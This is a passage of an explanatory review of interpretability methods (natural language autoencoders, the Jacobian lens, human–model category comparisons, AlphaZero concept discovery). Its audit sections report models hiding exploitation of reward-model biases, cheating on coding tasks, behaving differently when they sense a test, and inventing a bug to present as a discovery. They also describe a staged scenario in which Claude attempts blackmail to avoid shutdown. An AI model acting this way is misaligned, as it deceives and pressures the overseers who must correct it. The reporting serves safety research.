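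The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The team now starts by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. They prompted Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text, so the describer begins with another model's guesses, in human vocabulary. The team later penalises the describer for drifting too far from this starting point.

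The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. This fraction was 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the descriptions do not seem to rely on a secret code between the two copies.

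### What audits of Claude found with NLAs

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples. The descriptions only had to suggest a hypothesis, because the researchers could check it against the training data.

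The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit and carrots. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran the original and edited descriptions through the rebuilder, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

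It is harder to confirm what the NLA reveals about evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the flagging rate or left it unchanged.

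Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would pass all these checks just as well as a belief about being tested. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. The checks show that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but not which description of that state is right.

In a final exercise, AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify reward-model bias as the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate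 to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The describer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model and so had absorbed the same documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory of them and not from the activation.

### How often the descriptions are true

NLA descriptions contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for themes and checking anything important by other means.

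Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four publicly released NLAs. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. But when another judge had only the description and ten possible continuations of the text, it chose the real one 97–99% of the time, so the descriptions still carry a great deal of information about the activation.

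The 76–93% counts claims that the text doesn't support, some of which could still be true. If the describer correctly reported that the model was planning to write "rabbit", the claim would count as unsupported because the word is not in the text yet. But many of the unsupported claims can't be explained this way. For example, one source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

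*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether a description helps to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. The experiment used a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for the model Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations, and the rebuilder stood in for the human monitor. The rebuilder turned each candidate account into an activation and chose the account whose activation was closest to the original. It chose the true account in all 320 comparisons where the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations.

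The harder rivals were copies of the true account in which another language model had changed one, two or four claims. In one case the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The true account beat these copies only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single changed claim it won 60% of the time, but the 95% interval was 47–73%, so this could be chance. A human monitor would presumably find it harder to tell the true account from an altered copy, since the rebuilder was trained alongside the describer and had the real activation to compare with.

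However, the experiment assumes that the describer's original account is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same language model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already made up, replacing it with "copyright" would not make the account less accurate, and a score near 50% would be the right result. The low scores may therefore be partly due to false claims in the original accounts. The test also covers only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Claims about what the model plans or intends matter more for monitoring, but nobody has correct answers to check them against.

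### Why reconstruction rewards identification

The reward compares one rebuilt activation with one original, and does not require the text to rule out a false account of the same activation. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an imaginary two-part description. The first part lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that activate a state, and the second gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the rebuilder to find the right region of activation space. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

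Denamganaï measured how small these movements are. The rebuilt activation typically missed the original by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the description moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The penalty for a false claim is therefore about 0.06 degrees. The penalty for light paraphrases that kept every claim true averaged 1.78 degrees, so a true account in new words loses more reward than a false one in nearly the same words.

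Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. An NLA can also earn much of the reward by quoting the source text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a rebuilder on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions contained an average of 11 consecutive tokens copied from the text.

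### Attempts to repair the reward

Lek and colleagues point out a second weakness, which is that a description can be informative without bringing the rebuilt activation any closer to the original on average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal, which rules out half the possibilities. The rebuilder still has to choose one direction, and it might choose right. The squared distance is then 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, an average of 2. Without the description, the same choice gives squared distances of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

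Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the rebuilder the description together with a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a·h + b·noise, where a² + b² = 1

The rebuilder has to estimate the noise, and the describer's reward depends on how accurately the rebuilder does this over a wide range of noise levels. If the noisy copy lies midway between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right, so the describer now earns a reward for using it.

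| Language model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative and contained fewer invented details, but most of their claims still lacked support. This is unsurprising because the new reward does not check claims against the text either.

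Bazzani and Mossing added such a check. In a short final phase of training, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. When they applied the check throughout training, the describer learned to be vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, a standard NLA produced a description that included a non-existent Korean club at Loyola, while the supervised one described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Vagueness makes errors easier to avoid, just as a label that is too broad can do well on detection.

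They also let the describer read 28 layers at once, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions, and they built tests that resemble real audits. In one test, the language model Qwen3-8B had to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions provided information that the model represented but could not readily report.

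Another test involved determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither the new design nor longer training improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal a book's period, although reconstruction was still improving. Improving reconstruction can evidently remove information that an auditor would want from the descriptions.

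### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use no describer. They ask which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. A small change to the activation h at one layer and position t changes the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and the researchers average it over positions and 1,000 texts:

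J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

They then apply the model's own last step, the comparison with its token directions:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The rows of W are the token directions, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output ranks the whole vocabulary.

The averaging separates a general tendency from a one-off effect. If a nudge in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, its average effect is 2. If it raises the score by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, the average is 0, so that direction adds nothing to the lens's score for "spider".

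For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. The label "spider" is therefore supported by the direction's effect on the answer as well as by correlation.

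### How much lies outside the verbalisable part

At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are active above chance. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from so few directions with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variation.

The J-space part of a representation is small but has a large influence on what the model can report. The team split the model's full representation of a concept, such as a sport, into the J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. When the model was about to name the sport it had chosen, replacing the J-space part with that of another sport brought the new sport into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the rest did so 5% of the time.

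To see what else depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model's translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while its performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements hardly fell. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them in the J-space.

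Categories that have human names can fall within the 90%, so it is not the share of the model's categories that lack one. When the model continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks lines at about the right column, but no numbers appear in the lens. If someone asks for the length of a line, numbers appear and the model answers "46". The model therefore uses line length, which has an ordinary name, even when the lens doesn't show it. Similarly, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed which language the model said a passage was in, but the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The sparse autoencoder features found outside the J-space suggest that much of what lies there is grammar and bookkeeping.

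The lens also has directions only for single tokens. In the audited model with the hidden interest in reward-model bias, the lens could show "reward" and "bias" but not the whole phrase or the belief that reward models have biases. Swapping small numbers often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the model calculates with them outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match the number tokens. They describe extensions for longer phrases but used single tokens for their main results.

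### What audits found with the lens

The lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". These two words never appeared there for a version of the model without the hidden objective. For a different model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's response to ordinary programming requests.

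The strongest evidence comes from a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the executive's affair, and also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

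A single word can be hard to interpret without knowing what it refers to. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read the staged scenario, when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug and present it as a discovery. In the first two cases the model was right to be suspicious, and in the third it was about to deceive someone. An alarm triggered by "fake" would treat all three cases the same way. An NLA can generate a sentence specifying who is faking what, but it often invents such details.

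Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space. A sufficiently well-trained behaviour might run outside it, as line-breaking does.

### What existing words leave out

Both methods always produce words. The lens ranks the vocabulary for any activation, so some word comes first even in the first third of the layers, where the rankings are mostly noise. If a model had a category that cut across all human concepts, the lens would still show the nearest words, and the output would look like any other result.

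A category could sometimes be recognized from its members. After Sonnet 4.5 had read eight animal names, the lens filled with animals, including many that were not among the eight. A category that has no name, but whose members do, might similarly appear as an odd but consistent list, which a person could study as they would a feature's top examples. This would not work for a category of spacings, rhythms or protein shapes, whose members are not words.

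An NLA is more promising in principle because it can combine words to describe things that have no name. But its reward does little to encourage such descriptions, because it can identify an activation by quoting the text or naming the topic. A reader would then see a familiar topic where the model has an unfamiliar category. Training also keeps the NLA's descriptions close in style to Claude's summaries. The 20–40% of variance that NLAs fail to explain might contain unfamiliar categories, or it might be unimportant detail.

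A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may not be able to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations.

One advantage of sparse autoencoders is that even a feature with no good label has a set of inputs on which it fires, so people can tell from a low F1 that a label doesn't fit. An NLA provides only the description, and a fluent description of the wrong category can rebuild the activation almost as well as a description of the right one.

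## Comparisons with how people sort and judge things

A model could have the same categories as people and still arrange the members quite differently. Annotations record that a photo shows a bird, but not whether people would group the bird with a cat or with a plane, or how good an example of a bird they think it is. Psychologists measure both with experiments that researchers now also run on models.

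### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without being told which properties to consider. Whether two objects go together can depend on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together as foods when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

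Most recent studies use THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Over 12,000 people recruited online judged 4.7 million triplets, or 0.44% of the total.

An algorithm then looks for the properties behind these choices. It gives every object a list of weights, none of them negative, and measures the similarity s of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the results. The predicted probability that people treat objects i and j as the matching pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

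P = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

The weights start at random. Training adjusts them to predict the recorded choices, while keeping most of them near zero. Suppose it arrives at these weights:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 |
| Wine | 1 | 1 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 1, and neither has anything in common with the table, so people should pair them with a probability of e/(e + 2), or 0.58. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2, and the probability of pairing tomato and milk falls to 0.21.

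The algorithm uses no labels, so people name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights. Here they would probably choose "food" and "drink". This is much like labelling a feature from its top examples and carries the same risks.

The best-known analysis of the human choices found 66 dimensions. Even dimensions derived from people's choices don't always fit a single word. The names listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "animal-related", "textile" and "red", but also "wood-related or brown" and "repetitive or spiky". The number of dimensions also depends on the method. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) found only 35 in the same 4.7 million choices.

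### Vision networks rely more on appearance

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded its activations for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and simulated 20 million choices, each time pairing the two photographs with the most similar activations. This gave 70 dimensions, while the same analysis of the human choices gave 68.

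Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as "food-related", "round" or "green". Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual or mainly semantic (concerned with what a thing is), without knowing which ones came from people. Most human dimensions were semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias towards appearance. The bias was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions as well as images.

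Similarities between objects in VGG-16 correlated at 0.55 with those derived from people's choices. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but Mahner and colleagues found that even these could differ in which images scored high. In one dimension that seemed to stand for animals, some animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. Two common checks had missed such problems. Heat maps showed that the dimensions responded to the expected parts of images, and images generated to maximise a dimension looked like its label. The mismatch appeared only when the researchers looked for images that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

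The network often made the same choice as people while relying on different dimensions, so agreement on choices is weak evidence of shared categories.

In 2026, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models. People found dimensions that recurred across models easier to interpret than dimensions specific to one model. The recurring dimensions also predicted human choices better, with 42% accuracy compared with 37%, where guessing gives 33%. Because people disagree, even always predicting the most popular answer would be right only about 67% of the time, a limit known as the noise ceiling. The recurring dimensions therefore cover about a quarter of the distance from chance to the ceiling, and the model-specific ones about a tenth. If models are converging, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, they seem to be converging on something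 that overlaps only partly with human judgement.

### Language models rely more on meaning

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the 4.7 million questions to two models directly. GPT-3.5 read a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which can process images, saw the photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the human set:

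| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that are easy to name | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | |
| Objects sorted correctly into 18 categories using the dimensions | 83% | 78% | 87% |

Nearly all the models' dimensions could be named, but only about half of GPT-3.5's and two thirds of Gemini's matched one that people use in this task. The threshold for a match, a correlation of 0.4, is also generous, since two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16% of their variance. A category can therefore be easy to name even if people don't use it in their own judgements.

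Some mismatches were splits and mergers. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini had an "insect-related" dimension that combined the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting". Both models lacked the human dimensions for red and black.

The language models thus differ from people in the opposite direction to the vision networks. Their inputs probably explain much of this, because the descriptions GPT-3.5 read were mostly dictionary-style definitions, which often leave out colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap for about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text came close to human ratings on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or movement-related ones. Training on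 images reduced this gap.

Dimensions derived from a model's answers may also differ from those in its activations. Du and colleagues compared the two for Qwen2-VL, using 48 objects. Similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, and those based on its activations had a correlation of 0.42. The gap might be smaller for the whole model, because the activations came only from the part that processes images. For the text model Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations with people's similarities were 0.51 and 0.49, but the correlation between its answer-based and activation-based similarities was only 0.55. A model's answers about which objects are alike are therefore not a reliable guide to its internal categories.

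### Bird, robin and penguin

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured such judgments in the 1970s. In one of her studies, 209 native English speakers rated items in ten categories on a scale from 1 (most typical) to 7, according to *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021).

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, combined two of Rosch's studies with a third from 1978, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They ran k-means on the activations of more than 40 language models, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the result by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

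The models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a model from 2018 with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, did nearly as well as modern models. A model can apparently recover much of the boundary between birds and furniture from little more than which words occur in similar contexts.

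For typicality, they ranked items by how similar each one's activation was to that of the category's name, and compared this ranking with the human ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best were generally worse at matching the human typicality ratings.

These results are compatible because a boundary depends on large differences between categories, while typicality depends on small differences within one. Suppose the similarities of "robin", "eagle" and "penguin" to "bird" are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one model and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another, and every fish has a similarity of 0.2 in both. Both models separate birds from fish perfectly, but if people rank the robin as the most typical bird and the penguin as the least, the first model has a rank correlation of 1 with their ranking and the second has −1.

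A model has no obvious need to rank the members of a category by how typical people find them. People judge a robin to be a typical bird because of its size, song and ability to fly, but text about penguins may well mention that they are birds more often than text about robins does. People also judge the same thing by different properties in different situations, which a single fixed measure of similarity cannot capture. *LECAT* (2026) gives the example of a lime, which shoppers recognise by its colour and shape but diners recognise by its sourness.

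Other measurements do find typicality in language models. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) measured how much probability a model gives to a category's name after a prompt that mentions the item. For every model tested, this probability followed human typicality ratings in nearly all categories. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), GPT-4, like people, judged an argument about a whole category to be stronger when it started from a typical member, while GPT-3.5 did not do so reliably. The models therefore seem to contain information about typicality, but similarity to the word "bird" is a poor way to extract it, because that word's activation need not lie in the middle of the activations for individual birds.

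Sparse autoencoders don't extract it either, at least when researchers only count shared features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the experiment with features in place of whole activations. They measured the similarity of two words by the intersection over union of their active features. In their main tests on the small model Gemma 3 270M, this measure recovered human categories no better than the original activations did, and its correlations with typicality were close to zero for most categories.

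They then checked what happens when an adjective comes before a noun. Some of the features that were active on "shovel" alone stopped activating on "yellow shovel", even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If features stood for separate concepts, "yellow shovel" should have activated the features for "shovel" and added some for "yellow". It is therefore risky to treat a list of active features as a list of the concepts present.

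### Whether models compress more than people

Sorting things into categories saves effort but loses detail. Shani and colleagues measured this trade-off with a quantity L, which is lower for a better balance:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that a category provides about which item is meant. It has the same formula as the information that labels give about features, so it is 0 if everything is in one category and highest if every item has its own. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's activation and the centre of its category. The researchers set β to 1.

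The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that are less efficient but preserve more nuance.

But the comparison favours the clusters from the start, because k-means works by reducing exactly this distortion. The human data are ratings and not points in space, so computing a distortion for the human categories means using positions from a model. Suppose a model places the robin, sparrow and penguin at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and three fish at 6, 7 and 8:

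| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: three birds, three fish | 1.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| k-means: robin and sparrow, penguin with the fish | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

The second grouping has half the L of the first, even though it puts the penguin with the fish. A lower L mainly shows that human categories don't follow the model's distances, which we already knew from the imperfect match with human categories. It is not good evidence that people compress less.

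Research on human language has reached almost the opposite conclusion with a related measure, the information bottleneck, which compares the complexity of a set of words with how much a listener learns from them about the things they describe. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) explains that the colour words of human languages are close to the best possible trade-off by this measure. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) recounts how researchers have since extended the approach to tense and to systems of grammatical person. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models from five families also come close to optimal compression for predicting text. People and models may both compress efficiently but keep different information.

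### How much people agree with one another

We can't expect a model to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In the odd-one-out task, disagreement between people limits accuracy to about 67%. Du and colleagues found that the 66 human dimensions correctly predict 64% of the choices left out of the algorithm's training data.

People's typicality ratings agree with each other far more than with most models' activations. *Penguins don't fly*, a study of how people with aphasia name pictures, found that its typicality ratings had correlations of 0.80 and 0.84 with those from two earlier groups of raters. Disagreement among people therefore can't explain model correlations below 0.2. The gap is smaller for colour. In *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024), GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours go with 70 concepts had an average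 correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample.

All these baselines compare averages over many people, which hide individual differences. In *THINGSplus*, a set of ratings for the THINGS objects, the typicality ratings had an average consistency of 0.97 over 53 categories. But if n people rate the same items and any two of them have a correlation of r, the consistency of their average is

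nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 40 raters, the average rating has a reliability of 0.97 even if any two raters correlate at only 0.45. A model could therefore match the average imperfectly and still differ from it by no more than most individuals do.

Groups of people can also differ systematically. In *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, IT professionals gave lower typicality ratings to examples of artificial intelligence than other people did, and ranked some of the examples differently. A model that matched the professionals' judgments would look wrong if compared with everyone else's.

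The judges in the main datasets came from a narrow range of cultures. Rosch's 1975 raters were native English speakers, and Du and colleagues warn that the online participants were mostly English speakers comfortable with technology. The objects in THINGS were chosen to represent the nouns of American English, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. These data can't show whether a dimension missing from the human set is foreign to people in general or only to this group.

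The choice of items also affects the results. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that the human dimensions are based on one photograph per object, so an apple's weight on "red" depends on which apple people saw. When people compared 600 photographs of materials instead of objects, *Core dimensions of human material perception* found 36 dimensions, many describing texture and how surfaces reflect light. People's preference for meaning over appearance may therefore arise partly because they were shown familiar objects with familiar names. The odd-one-out studies did not test abstract concepts such as honesty or risk, which cannot be photographed in the same way.

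## Categories with no human name: case studies and attempts to teach them

Psychologists can only measure judgements that people already make, but a model that outperforms people may rely on categories that nobody has judgements about yet. A well-known hint of this is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators. However, a single move could come from extra calculation rather than a new category. Finding such a category inside a model and teaching it to someone would be better evidence.

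### Looking for new chess concepts in AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations. Shared training data can't explain this agreement, so the finding gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, although people and AlphaZero share the rules and the aim of winning.

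The agreement may not extend to every layer of a chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. But those layers might just drop information the network no longer needs for choosing a move, without replacing it with new concepts.

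In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched directly for new concepts. AlphaZero combines a search through possible continuations with a network that outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. For any position, the search yields a preferred line of play and several worse ones. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present in the network's activations along the preferred line than along the worse ones.

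The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in the activation. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation z. They look for the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

as small as possible while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a worse one. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

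Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Along the preferred line it is (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along the worse line it is (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The inequality needs a margin, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. With a margin of 1, the smallest v that satisfies it is (0.5, 0). The first number is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so it is enough to tell the lines apart. The researchers also add worse lines that branch off after one or more moves. Each adds conditions that v must meet, which makes v less likely to be a mixture of several concepts.

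### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

This method produces many vectors that stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find more promising ones, the team started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. If a concept explains such a disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

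The team then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network:

1. Collect positions, called prototypes, in which the same v separates the preferred line from a worse one.
2. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them.
3. Train this student to imitate the final version's moves on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the other prototypes.

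This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples the team shows, a student trained for 50 rounds on a small set of prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students trained on prototypes also improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when tested on random positions. Prototypes may therefore partly be better training material in general, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concept.

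The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. A concept's novelty score is

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human-game directions) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero-game directions)

For example, errors of 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 0.1. A concept passed if its score was positive for every number of directions tried. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

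At layer 19 of the network, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, even though the input positions from human games varied slightly more. But a positive novelty score only means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so some grandmaster may still have had the same idea and rarely had the chance to use it.

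### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

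| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One of these concepts involves quiet moves that improve the position of the pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. In another puzzle for this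 concept, White prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which a grandmaster described as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what these two positions have in common. They used a graph to link the new concept to familiar ones and found connections to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but neither is a good name for it. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. If that improvement is real, a person can learn part of a category from examples without having a word for it.

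It is less certain that the improvement came from learning these particular concepts. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the reported standard error was 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance alone would still rarely produce an average gain of 0.85, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

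A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The team also trained the student network on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, so we can't rule out that they simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think top players are less prone to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so we can't separate differences between players from differences between concepts. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

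### Neurons that may be coherent but unnamed

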